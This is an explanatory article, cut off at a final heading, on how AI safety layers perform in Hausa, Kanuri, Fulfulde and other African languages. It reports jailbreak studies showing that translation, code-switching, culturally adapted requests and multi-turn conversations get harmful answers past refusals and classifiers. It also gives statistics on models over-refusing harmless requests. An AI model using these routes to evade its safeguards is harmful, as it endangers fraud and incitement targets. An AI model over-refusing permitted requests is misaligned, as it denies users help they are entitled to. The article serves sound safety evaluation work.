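# Safety classifiers and refusals in low-resource African languages

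## How the safety layers work, and the languages in question

Safety classifiers and refusals are two of the main ways AI companies limit the misuse of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a refusal, the model declines a request. A safety classifier, or guard model, is a separate program that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe, so that the company can block it. Companies also monitor how accounts behave over time. They built and tested most of these safeguards in English. There is much less evidence on how the safeguards perform in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training and testing AI systems.

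Most African languages are low-resource. Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa, is the best-studied case here. Safety measurements barely exist for Kanuri and Fulfulde, two languages of the same region. The shortage extends well beyond Africa. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers.

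### One request, four layers

When a user asks a chatbot in Hausa for help making a weapon, a typical commercial system has four layers to prevent harm: a classifier on the input, the model's trained refusal, a classifier on the output, and monitoring of the account. Companies group these layers differently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which preceded the release of the GPT-6 Astra model, uses three headings: model refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with disruption of threats.

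The input classifier receives the prompt, sometimes with earlier turns of the conversation, and produces a label or a score. The company's rules then determine what action to take. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that check prompts, answers and uploads. A detection usually leads to a warning or a block, and in rare cases a ban. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, also has a milder option, described in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) to steer the reply without stopping it.

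Each of Anthropic's classifiers is a Claude model prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation. How well it handles Hausa therefore depends on the underlying model and on any Hausa examples in the extra training. If the classifier does not recognise the Hausa words for the weapon, the prompt goes through with a low risk score. That score looks the same whether the text was harmless or unreadable, so nobody is alerted that the check failed.

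Next the model receives the prompt and writes a reply. It may refuse, as the safeguard intends, or it may substantively fulfil the request. It may also do neither, usually because it did not understand the prompt or could not write the language. This third outcome, a deflection, causes no immediate harm, but it is an unreliable safeguard because it disappears once the model's Hausa improves. For refusal to work, the model has to process the Hausa sentence well enough to identify what the user wants, and it must have been trained to refuse such requests in Hausa as well as in English.

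If the model does answer, the output classifier receives the text, in some systems while the model is still writing it. The answer may be in Hausa, English, or a mixture, and a classifier that works badly in Hausa might still catch a harmful answer in English. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. Anthropic made the change for a reason unrelated to African languages. Attackers had been getting models to disguise dangerous answers in innocent words, and such answers look harmful only when read with the question. In human testing, the change cut successful attacks by more than half, but it required 50% more computation.

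To reduce computing costs, Anthropic first screens all traffic with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. These are numbers the model already computes to produce each word. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that costs more to run. Many false alarms are acceptable because they only trigger this second check, but misses must be rare because the stronger classifier never receives those exchanges. Catching a harmful request in Hausa therefore depends on whether it produces activations resembling those of the same request in English.

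The last layer monitors accounts and patterns across conversations, using classifier flags, user reports and summaries of past activity. For some risks, Anthropic uses what it calls hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarises individual interactions and a further analysis of the summaries checks for problems that no single conversation would reveal, such as an automated influence campaign. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that search for worrying activity at scale, with an assessment when they flag an account or a conversation. Human reviewers may then decide on a warning, a restriction or a termination, and the user can appeal, according to OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*. A summary of a Hausa conversation is only as good as the summarising model's Hausa, and a reviewer who does not read the language has to trust a translation.

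When a harmful answer reaches a Hausa speaker, outsiders can't easily tell which layer failed. The Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear whether weaker safety performance outside English comes from the model, the classifiers around it, or both, and recommends testing the bare model and the finished product separately. Many published figures cover only the bare model. For instance, the safety benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) were run without system-level safeguards, so they are weak evidence of what a user of the full product would receive.

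Safety layers help most when they fail on different requests. OpenAI trains its refusals on biological topics separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. But separate training doesn't protect against a gap that all the training sets share. If the refusal examples, the classifier's examples and the monitoring tools all contain almost no Hausa, the layers are likely to miss the same requests.

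### How a model comes to refuse

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. After this stage, it continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers add that tendency later, commonly in two steps.

Safety training begins with supervised examples. People, or another model, write good replies to a large set of prompts, refusing harmful requests and giving useful answers to harmless ones. Training then adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make these replies more probable. With enough examples, the model also declines harmful requests that were not in the set, provided they are similar enough to ones that were.

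In preference training, which comes next, the model writes two or more replies to a prompt, and a human rater or an LLM judge (a language model that labels another model's replies) picks the best one. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to score replies by predicting these choices, and then adjust the first model so that its replies score higher. This step can teach distinctions that are hard to write down as examples, such as the difference between a plain refusal and one that still points a distressed user to help. Anthropic mentions updating its reward models as one remedy when it finds harmful replies in testing.

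Training a model to avoid harm tends to make it refuse harmless requests too, and developers have to correct for this. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and its frequency is the false refusal rate. The biology results for GPT-6 Astra show a small example of this trade-off. It gave safe replies to 99.8% of severe requests, up from 94.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of benign requests it handled without over-refusing fell from 98.9% to 97.8%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression.

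For safety training to cover Hausa, someone has to write Hausa examples, raters have to be able to read the Hausa replies, and the reward model has to score them sensibly. The Frontier Model Forum reports that safety training rarely takes place outside English, and that where it does, it covers a handful of high-resource languages. Refusals in Hausa therefore depend mostly on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies behaviour learned in one language to another.

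### Counting a classifier's mistakes

A classifier can miss harmful text, which researchers measure with recall, or flag harmless text, which they measure with precision. A hypothetical test might contain 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful.

| | Flagged as unsafe | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is about 73 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays near the lower of its two inputs. A useless classifier that flagged all 1,000 prompts would have 100% recall and 10% precision, which gives an ordinary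 average of 55 but an F1 score of 18.

Now suppose that on a Hausa version of the same test the classifier flags only 40 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones. Precision rises to 80%, recall halves to 40%, and F1 falls from 73 to 53. A reader who saw only the F1 scores could not tell whether the classifier was missing more harmful prompts in Hausa or raising more false alarms, which need quite different remedies.

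Test sets also contain far more harmful prompts than real traffic does. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the error rates in the table hold, then out of 100,000 prompts the classifier catches 80 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 4,400 harmless ones, so precision falls to under 2%. This is why companies work hard to reduce false alarms. Anthropic reports that its newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic, which in this example would mean about 50 wrong refusals instead of 4,400. But that rate is an average across all users. If Hausa made up a tiny part of the traffic, its speakers could face a far higher rate with little effect on the average.

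### Hausa, Kanuri and Fulfulde

The three languages share a region and many bilingual speakers but belong to three different language families. The estimates below date from 2014 to 2024.

| Language | Family | Native speakers | Where people speak it | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | Afroasiatic (Chadic branch) | 58 million | Northern Nigeria and southern Niger; a common second language across West Africa | Latin, Ajami |
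| Kanuri | Saharan | 10.6 million | Around Lake Chad, in Nigeria, Niger, Chad and Cameroon | Latin, Ajami |
| Fulfulde, or Fula | Niger–Congo (Atlantic branch) | 37 million, including 17 million for Nigerian Fulfulde | Across the Sahel and West Africa | Latin, Ajami, Adlam |

Published totals for Hausa speakers differ by a factor of about two. Intelpoint's *English language holds global lead with 1.5 billion speakers* gives 94.4 million, which is consistent with 58 million native speakers plus some 36 million second-language speakers. An introductory text by linwu, in *About Hausa*, puts the total at 40 to 50 million and notes that estimates depend on who counts as a speaker. This can't explain the whole difference, because 40 to 50 million is below even the native count. Repeated use of older figures probably explains some of the rest. The larger number is the relevant one for safety, since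 second-language speakers also type Hausa into chatbots. Niger made Hausa its sole official language in 2025, replacing French.

Boko, a Latin alphabet, has been the main script for Hausa since the 1950s. It includes hooked letters such as ɓ, ɗ and ƙ, which people often type as plain b, d and k. Spelling differs slightly between Nigeria and Niger. Hausa is tonal, but ordinary Boko spelling does not mark tone, so some different words are spelled the same. Ajami, a form of the Arabic script adapted to several African languages, survives for Hausa mainly in Islamic schools and religious literature, and it has two spelling traditions. A classifier trained on Boko text may have learned little that helps it classify the same sentence in Ajami.

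Kanuri is more a chain of related dialects than a single uniform language. Central Kanuri, also called Yerwa, has about 9 million native speakers. Manga Kanuri, the second largest variety, has 1.2 million speakers, mainly in the Zinder and Diffa regions of Niger. Many Kanuri speakers in Nigeria and Niger also know Hausa.

Fulfulde varies even more, so a test in one variety is weak evidence about another. The international standard for language codes lists nine varieties, from Pulaar in Senegal to the Adamawa Fulfulde of Cameroon, Chad and Nigeria, which has 3 million native speakers and nearly as many second-language speakers. Fulfulde is written in Latin, Ajami and Adlam, a recent script created for the language.

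Code-switching, the mixing of two languages within one utterance, is common among Hausa speakers, who mix in English in Nigeria and French in Niger. The Frontier Model Forum lists mixed-language prompts and changes of script among the ways attackers get past filters trained mostly on text in one language. Many people in Kano or Maiduguri write this way without trying to evade anything, and a safeguard trained only on textbook Hausa will be unreliable for them too.

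These languages are neither small nor dying. Glottolog's *Hausa States Fulfulde* classes Nigerian Fulfulde as not endangered and as a language of wider communication, used in religion, literature, education and trade. "Low-resource" means that little data is available, and how little varies by language. Hausa has working translation systems and a growing number of benchmarks (standard test sets), which make it possible to measure refusals in Hausa. Kanuri and Fulfulde appear in little besides a few very broad multilingual collections. With so little to test on, a claim that a safeguard "supports African languages" could be true of Hausa without showing whether the safeguard works in Kanuri.

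### Who bears the errors

When safety layers miss harm, the victims are often people who never used the chatbot, such as the target of a fraud or a community targeted by incitement. Users can also be harmed, for instance when someone writes about suicide in Kanuri and gets no appropriate response. Over-refusal affects people with legitimate questions, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a farmer asking about pesticide.

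Speakers of low-resource languages may well get both more harmful output and models that are worse at following instructions. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 207 studies for their position paper, *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*. They report that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese, while the models' ability to follow instructions drops by 20 percentage points. The 35% figure covers a group of languages, so it does not measure Hausa alone.

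Around Lake Chad, where the armed groups Boko Haram and ISWAP operate, undetected incitement can put people in physical danger. The Nigerian news outlet HumAngle writes in *AI Cannot Protect What It Does Not Understand* that moderation systems that work well in English often fail to detect incitement in Hausa and Kanuri. The article is about social media platforms, not chatbots. It gives no error rates, and it promotes an AI lab that HumAngle plans to build. Its claim is best read as a report from people who know the area, and still needs to be tested with measurements.

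HumAngle gives more specific examples of words whose meanings depend on who uses them and where, such as *hijrah* (migration), *bay'ah* (a pledge of allegiance) and *takfir* (declaring a fellow Muslim an unbeliever). These words occur in armed groups' propaganda and in ordinary religious teaching. A classifier that relied on these words alone would block a teacher's question about Islamic history and miss a recruiter who avoided them.

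## What models do with harmful requests in African languages

The model's trained refusal is the easiest of the four safety layers for outsiders to study, because anyone with access to a model can send it harmful requests and sort the replies. This work began for African languages in 2023, when researchers tested whether translation alone could get a request past GPT-4's refusals.

### The translation tests of 2023

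In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something that its safety training should prevent. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested whether translation alone would work as a jailbreak. They used Google Translate to put 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public English test set, into twelve languages, then translated GPT-4's replies back into English and sorted them by hand. Fewer than 1% of the requests succeeded in English, compared with 53% in Zulu, the only sub-Saharan African language in the test.

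The paper is better known for a higher figure, 79%, which combines Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani and counts a request as successful if it worked in any of the four. That is a fair measure of what an attacker can achieve by trying several languages, but a poor guide to what a Zulu speaker would ordinarily encounter. If success in each language had been independent of success in the others, the combined rate would have been about 84%. The observed rate was somewhat lower, so the same requests tended to get through in several languages. Still, about a quarter of all requests failed in Zulu and worked in at least one of the other three.

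Yong and colleagues also labeled replies "unclear" when GPT-4 produced nonsense, misread a key word, or only identified the language and translated the request. The label applied to 30% of replies in Zulu and about two thirds in Hmong and Guarani. GPT-4 refused 5% of the requests in Hmong, compared with 99% in English, but only 29% of the Hmong requests succeeded. The researchers did not determine whether the machine translation had garbled the requests or GPT-4 was too weak in the language to handle them.

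Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tested the same version of GPT-4 in Swahili and found a much lower rate than the 53% for Zulu. Their test set, MultiJail, contains 315 harmful English prompts and translations by native speakers into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 6.3% of the Swahili prompts and 1.0% of the English ones. For the model then behind ChatGPT, the rates were 7.9% and 0.6%. Swahili has much more digital text than Zulu, which probably explains part of the difference between the studies. The two studies also used different prompts, and Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 itself label the replies after machine translation into English.

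MultiJail also has a much higher Swahili figure for ChatGPT, 83%, from a separate experiment in which Deng and colleagues added a ready-made English jailbreak instruction to every prompt. That instruction succeeded 72% of the time with the English prompts, so most of the effect was unrelated to Swahili.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested newer models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*. Single translated requests mostly no longer got past the models' safeguards, but longer conversations often still did. For Swahili this is a smaller change than it might seem, because translation alone rarely worked in 2023 either.

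### What TukaBench tests

The early tests translated requests written by and for English speakers, so they could not show how a model handles a request about Nigerian exam boards or mobile-money fraud. They also did not include Hausa. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) was designed to fill both gaps. It covers Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba, with 986 prompts per language in five sets, except for Xhosa, which lacks the last set and has 643.

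| Set | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Translated, harmful | 100 | Requests from JailbreakBench, a standard English benchmark, with their Western context kept |
| Translated, harmless | 100 | JailbreakBench's harmless requests on similar topics |
| Culturally adapted | 100 | The harmful JailbreakBench requests, moved to African places and institutions |
| Locally written | 343 | New harmful requests from writers in Nigeria |
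| Code-switched | 343 | The locally written requests in a mixture of the African language and English |

The sets are meant to be compared. If a model refuses a request in English but not its Hausa translation, the language is the likely reason. If it refuses the Western version of a request but not the African one, both in English, the setting or the wording must matter.

Two native speakers per language corrected machine-translated drafts. For the adapted set, they also replaced names where needed, so a Nigerian city might become a Kenyan one in Swahili. The locally written requests draw on local scenarios such as mob violence and pension scams. A third concern physical harm and a quarter concern fraud. Their writers worked in English and tested the requests on GPT-5.2 to find ones it would not easily recognise as harmful. Translators then put the requests into the seven languages.

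Akinode and colleagues sent the prompts to more than a dozen models with no added instructions. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, labelled each reply "jailbroken" if it substantively fulfilled the harmful request, "refused" if it explicitly refused, and "deflected" otherwise. The attack success rate is the share of replies labelled "jailbroken".

Akinode and colleagues introduced the third label, deflection, to capture replies from models that had not understood the prompt, but their instructions to the judge describe it more broadly, as an irrelevant, incomplete or evasive reply. If a model understands a Hausa request and steers towards something harmless without saying no, its reply would probably get this label too. The deflection rate is therefore an upper limit on how often models failed to understand, and some deflections may be good behaviour.

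### Where the missing refusals went

The table shows the average results for harmful requests across all models and the three harmful sets without code-switching. The African figures leave out Xhosa, for which some results were missing.

| | English | African languages | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 78.1% | 62.7% | −15.4 |
| Attack success rate | 15.8% | 17.2% | +1.4 |
| Deflection rate | 6.1% | 20.1% | +14.0 |

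Refusals fell by 15 points, while deflections rose by 14. Because the three rates add up to 100%, successful attacks rose by only 1 point. Someone who measured only refusals would therefore conclude that the safeguards had become much weaker, when the rate of successful attacks alone would suggest that almost nothing had changed.

Fewer refusals do not always mean more harmful answers, and GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the test, is the clearest example. It refused 56% of harmful requests in English and 18% in the African languages, but its attack success rate fell slightly, from 40% to 38%, because deflections rose from 4% to 44%. Other studies report only refusals. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), for example, found that refusals fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages, but this does not by itself show how many harmful answers replaced them.

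The averages also combine models that moved in opposite directions, so an average change near zero doesn't rule out a serious problem in a particular model. GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 17% in English to 24% in the African languages, and that of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 5% to 11%. The rate for xAI's Grok-4 fell from 23% to 9%. Google's open model Gemma-3-27B refused more often in the African languages than in English.

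In TukaBench, deflections on the locally written Amharic requests fell from 50% with Grok-3 to 27% with Grok-4.3. Refusals rose by about 17 points, but harmful answers also rose by 5 points.

How often models deflect is only loosely related to how much data each language has. Results are steadiest in Swahili, which has the most data of the seven languages, and Hausa comes fairly close. Models tend to give more deflections and harmful answers combined in Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba. Amharic is the exception, with far more deflections than Hausa despite similar resources. Akinode and colleagues suspect the cause is its Ge'ez script, which language models process less efficiently than the Latin alphabet.

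The benchmark does not include Kanuri or Fulfulde. Akinode and colleagues restricted it to languages for which they could find reliable translators and annotators, and they warn that their results may understate the problems in other languages. The best guess for Kanuri is probably a low refusal rate with many deflections, as with Hmong in 2023. The number of harmful answers that would remain is unknown.

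### A weak and a strong case in Hausa

The translated JailbreakBench requests give the cleanest comparison between English and Hausa because their content is the same in both languages. The table covers nine models and includes 95% confidence intervals, which show how much a result could vary with a different sample of 100 prompts.

| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, Hausa | Refusal, Hausa | Deflection, Hausa |
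|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 26% | 37% (28–46) | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 34% (25–43) | 45% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0% | 14% (8–21) | 75% | 11% |
| Grok-4.3 | 10% | 10% (5–16) | 82% | 8% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 7% | 9% (4–15) | 84% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 8% (3–14) | 85% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 6% (2–11) | 88% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 4% (1–8) | 93% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% (0–7) | 92% | 5% |

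Claude Haiku 4.5 is the weak model in the table. In English it refused 98 of the 100 requests and fulfilled 2, but in Hausa it refused 45 and fulfilled 34. That gap is too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error. An English-only test would have ranked the model among the safest in the table. A test in only one African language could also have missed the problem, because the model fulfilled 58% of requests in Yoruba but only 11% in Swahili and 8% in Amharic.

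GPT-5.2 does well, giving harmful answers to 1% of requests in English and 4% in Hausa. The intervals overlap, and a difference of three answers in 100 could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 does just as well. Haiku and Opus come from the same company, so a statement about "Claude in Hausa" means very little unless it names the model. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest of the three Claude models in the table, and developers often choose smaller models for services where cost matters.

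### Gains between model generations

Newer models from the same developer usually did better. On the translated Hausa requests, the attack success rate fell from 8% for GPT-4o to 4% for GPT-5.2, and from 37% for Grok-3 to 10% for Grok-4.3. The gains are clearer on the locally written requests, where there are more prompts. GPT-4o fulfilled 26% of those in Hausa and GPT-5.2 fulfilled 10%. Grok-3 fulfilled 37% and Grok-4.3 fulfilled 16%.

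Deflections mostly fell along with attack success. GPT-4o deflected 15% of the locally written Hausa requests and refused 60%, while GPT-5.2 deflected 8% and refused 82%. So the attack success rate fell because GPT-5.2 refused more requests, not because it understood fewer of them.

The Hausa results give some reason to expect the problem to shrink as new models are released, at least for the largest models, but the newer generation still has sizeable gaps in other languages. In Amharic, GPT-5.2 either fulfilled or deflected 43% of the locally written requests, compared with 17% in English. The TukaBench results also don't explain why the newer models improved. Developers may have added safety examples in African languages, or the models may have become better at applying their English training to other languages. Added examples in other African languages might do nothing for Kanuri, while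 better transfer from English might help if the model knows enough Kanuri.

### African settings, even in English

Akinode and colleagues conclude that cultural grounding makes models more vulnerable, and that testing only translated requests underestimates the risk. The Hausa figures support the second claim for most models. The table gives attack success rates in English, then Hausa, because comparing the two shows something that the averages hide.

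| Model | Translated | Culturally adapted | Locally written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% / 8% | 23% / 21% | 24% / 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% / 4% | 7% / 8% | 9% / 10% |
| Grok-4.3 | 10% / 10% | 20% / 10% | 24% / 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% / 34% | 17% / 43% | 23% / 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% / 3% | 11% / 6% | 20% / 13% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0% / 14% | 12% / 13% | 22% / 15% |

Much of the increase in attack success happens in English. Moving requests from a Western setting to an African one raises the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 3% to 23% in English and from 8% to 21% in Hausa. On the locally written requests, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-3.2 gave more harmful answers in English than in Hausa. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model in the table with a wide gap between the languages in every set.

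Safety training may contain too few examples about African institutions for models to recognise local frauds, whatever language the request is in. If so, a Nigerian who writes to chatbots only in English would still have weaker protection than an American, and developers could fix part of the problem without any Hausa data by writing more English examples about African life.

But there are other explanations. JailbreakBench has been public since 2024, and developers may have trained their models on its requests or similar ones, which would make the English rates in the first column unusually low. The adapted requests are also more detailed than the originals, as Akinode and colleagues acknowledge, so more than the setting changed. And the writers of the local set looked for requests that got past GPT-5.2 in English. This selection pushes up the English rates in the last column, perhaps for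 other models too, and translation into Hausa may have removed some of what made a request hard to recognise. A better test would apply the same selection to newly written Western requests and check whether models still did worse on the African ones.

Deflections also rose with the African settings. Claude Sonnet 5 deflected 6% of the translated Hausa requests and 25% of the culturally adapted ones. It refused 88 of the 100 translated requests, so poor comprehension of Hausa seems an unlikely cause of the increase. Partial or evasive answers to less familiar requests seem a better explanation.

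### Code-switching

Many Hausa speakers type in a way that is closer to the code-switched set than to textbook Hausa. A model produced the mixed versions from examples by bilingual speakers, and one bilingual annotator per language corrected whatever sounded unnatural.

Mixing in English words generally helped models understand the requests. In Hausa, deflections fell for nine of the twelve models with complete results, including DeepSeek-3.2, whose rate fell from 23% to 13%. For most models, harmful answers did not rise by a similar amount. GPT-5.2's attack success rate in Hausa rose by about one point, Grok-4.3's stayed the same and GPT-4o's fell slightly. For eleven of the twelve models, the change was between about −6 and +5 points. In these models, refusals mostly replaced deflections, which suggests that the English words let the trained refusal work as intended.

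Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. With plain Hausa, it deflected 54% of the locally written requests and fulfilled only 3%. With the code-switched versions, which mix in a few English words as bilingual users often do, it deflected 11% and fulfilled 29%. This put its attack success rate above GPT-5.2's and GPT-4o's, although a test in plain Hausa alone would have made it look like one of the safest models in the language. Poor Hausa can't fully explain the original deflections, because the model also deflected 22% of harmful requests in English.

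Three models instead deflected more when the languages were mixed. For Qwen-3.5-27B, an open Chinese model, deflections in Hausa rose from 18% to 46%. A company can't assume from the average that its model handles mixed text well.

### Harmless requests

A model could reach a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so TukaBench also includes 100 harmless requests. Their topics and vocabulary resemble those of the harmful set, which makes them much harder to distinguish from harmful requests than everyday questions are. GPT-5.2 refused 72% of these harmless requests in English and 66% in Hausa, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 46% and 47%. These rates are high in both languages, but neither model refused much more often in Hausa than in English. The published instructions for the judge describe the request as harmful. If the same instructions were used for the harmless set, some of the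 judge's labels may be too severe.

Combining the harmless and harmful requests makes it clearer what went wrong with Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how often it did what the user asked.

| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Harmless requests fulfilled | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| English | 47% | 2% |
| Hausa | 35% | 34% |

In English, the model fulfilled harmless requests far more often than harmful ones, but in Hausa it fulfilled both about equally often. It still refused more of the harmful requests in Hausa (45% against 23%), but it deflected 42% of the harmless ones, twice the share for harmful ones. The model was thus both less safe and less useful in Hausa, which is hard to see as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

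GPT-5.2 kept more of the distinction between harmless and harmful requests in Hausa, fulfilling 20% of the harmless ones and 4% of the harmful ones, but it still left most harmless requests unfulfilled.

### How far to trust the judge

All of these rates depend on GPT-4.1 reading Hausa, Igbo or Amharic correctly. To check this, Akinode and colleagues collected 1,500 replies from five models to the same 50 prompts in six languages. Three native speakers labelled each reply, and the majority label was used. They saw the English original, the translated prompt and the reply, and worked from the same three definitions as GPT-4.1.

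| Language | Judge agrees with native speakers | Most common label from native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | Refused, 62% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | Jailbroken, 48% |
| Chichewa | 66% | Jailbroken, 42% |
| Yoruba | 61% | Deflected, 39% |
| Igbo | 58% | Deflected, 51% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | Deflected, 63% |

In Amharic, a judge that labelled every reply "deflected" without reading it would have agreed with the native speakers about 63% of the time (right-hand column), more often than GPT-4.1 did. The Amharic rates above are therefore close to unusable as exact figures. Amharic was also the hardest language for people to label. The three speakers each chose a different label for 36 of the 250 replies, compared with 8 in Hausa.

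Hausa is in better shape, but the judge still disagreed with the native speakers on three replies in ten. What this does to an attack success rate depends on the direction of the mistakes. If the true rate is *p*, the judge recognises a share *s* of the harmful answers, and it wrongly marks a share *f* of the other replies as harmful, then

measured rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose the judge recognises half of the harmful answers and wrongly marks 3% of the rest as harmful. A true rate of 30% would then be measured as about 17%, and a true rate of 1% as 3.5%, mostly from false alarms. The same judge can therefore make a dangerous model look much safer than it is and a very safe one look slightly worse. The confidence intervals do not reflect these errors, because they account for the choice of prompts but are calculated as if every label were correct.

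The native speakers' labels suggest that the judge missed a lot of harm in Hausa. The next table compares the attack success rates from their labels on the 50 prompts with the judge's rates on the 343 locally written ones.

| Model, in Hausa | Judge, 343 prompts | Native speakers, 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 15% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 34% |

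The comparison is rough because the prompt sets differ, and with only 50 prompts, the native speakers' figures could easily be off by about 13 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, the speakers found 17 harmful answers among the 50, and the judge disagreed with them on about 12 replies. If all 12 were harmful answers that the judge missed, it flagged only 5, or 10%, which matches its rate on the larger set. If the judge also flagged some answers that the speakers considered harmless, it flagged more than 5, and the 50 prompts were probably harder than average. The gap between the two sets may reflect both missed answers and harder prompts. Either way, the figures of 4% to 10% for GPT-5.2 in Hausa look too low to rely on, and calling it a strong case means only that it did better than the other models.

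The native speakers' labels support the judge's ranking of the models more than its rates. Like the judge, the native speakers found fewer harmful answers from GPT-5.2 than from GPT-4o, and fewer from Grok-4 (38%) than from Grok-3. The improvements between generations seem to be real, though proportionally smaller than the judge's rates suggested. The native speakers did not label replies from any Claude model, so there is no such check for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

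The comparison between English and African languages is less reliable, because the study with native speakers did not include English, where GPT-4.1 is presumably a much more accurate judge. If the judge overlooks more harmful answers in Hausa than in English, the 1.4-point rise in the average attack success rate is an underestimate. The native speakers labelled only 10% of the Hausa replies as deflected and 48% as harmful. In Hausa, harmful answers may therefore have replaced refusals more often than the overall averages imply, while in Amharic and Igbo deflections do seem to have replaced most of them.

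Checking the judge cost about $900 for 4,500 labels at 20 cents each, not counting the cost of recruiting and supervising annotators. A company measuring its attack success rate in Hausa could afford to have native speakers label every reply.

### A second study, with native speakers throughout

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 400 harmful English prompts about Nigerian life and translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers per language, rather than an LLM judge, scored a sample of 2,160 replies from six models, 120 for each model and language. They recorded separately whether a reply was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt. The second score helps check TukaBench's claim about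 deflection. Three of the six models show the range of results.

| Model and language | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, English | 47% | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-4o Mini, Pidgin | 37% | 23% | 55% |
| GPT-4o Mini, Yoruba | 1% | 41% | 72% |
| Qwen3 32B, English | 34% | 13% | 99% |
| Qwen3 32B, Pidgin | 27% | 28% | 87% |
| Qwen3 32B, Yoruba | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 69% | 13% | 98% |
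| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Pidgin | 67% | 12% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Yoruba | 55% | 6% | 92% |

GPT-4o Mini and Qwen3 32B both stopped refusing almost entirely in Yoruba. Their refusal rates were identical, but the refusal rate alone doesn't show how often each model gave harmful answers. GPT-4o Mini understood most of the prompts and its harmful answers more than doubled, while Qwen3 32B understood almost nothing and gave almost no harmful answers.

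Results in Pidgin may indicate how a model like Qwen3 32B will behave as its Yoruba improves. Qwen3 32B understood 87% of the Pidgin prompts, and 28% of its replies were harmful, twice the English rate. The comparison is imperfect because Pidgin is much closer to English than Yoruba is. But the results are consistent with a dangerous middle stage, in which a model can answer in a language but does not yet refuse reliably in it.

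Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts and still refused more than half of them. It also gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English. Anyanwu and colleagues could not determine what in its training made it behave differently from other models.

The scores for understanding are also flawed. GPT-4o Mini scored 50% in English, but it surely understands more of the prompts than that. It refused 47% of them, so the annotators may have counted its short refusals as showing no understanding, although they can't have done the same for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which refused 69% and scored 98%. The very low scores in Yoruba are more convincing because the replies support them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that scored 8%, sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, and Aya 101, which was built to cover 101 languages including Yoruba, repeated stock phrases unrelated to the request.

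## How refusals are counted, and what two Hausa audits show

A refusal rate depends on how researchers decide which replies count as refusals. They have four main methods: searching the replies for stock phrases, running a trained classifier, using an LLM judge, and asking people who speak the language. All four can misclassify replies in Hausa, and the errors are large enough to change the apparent findings of two Hausa audits.

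### Searching for English phrases

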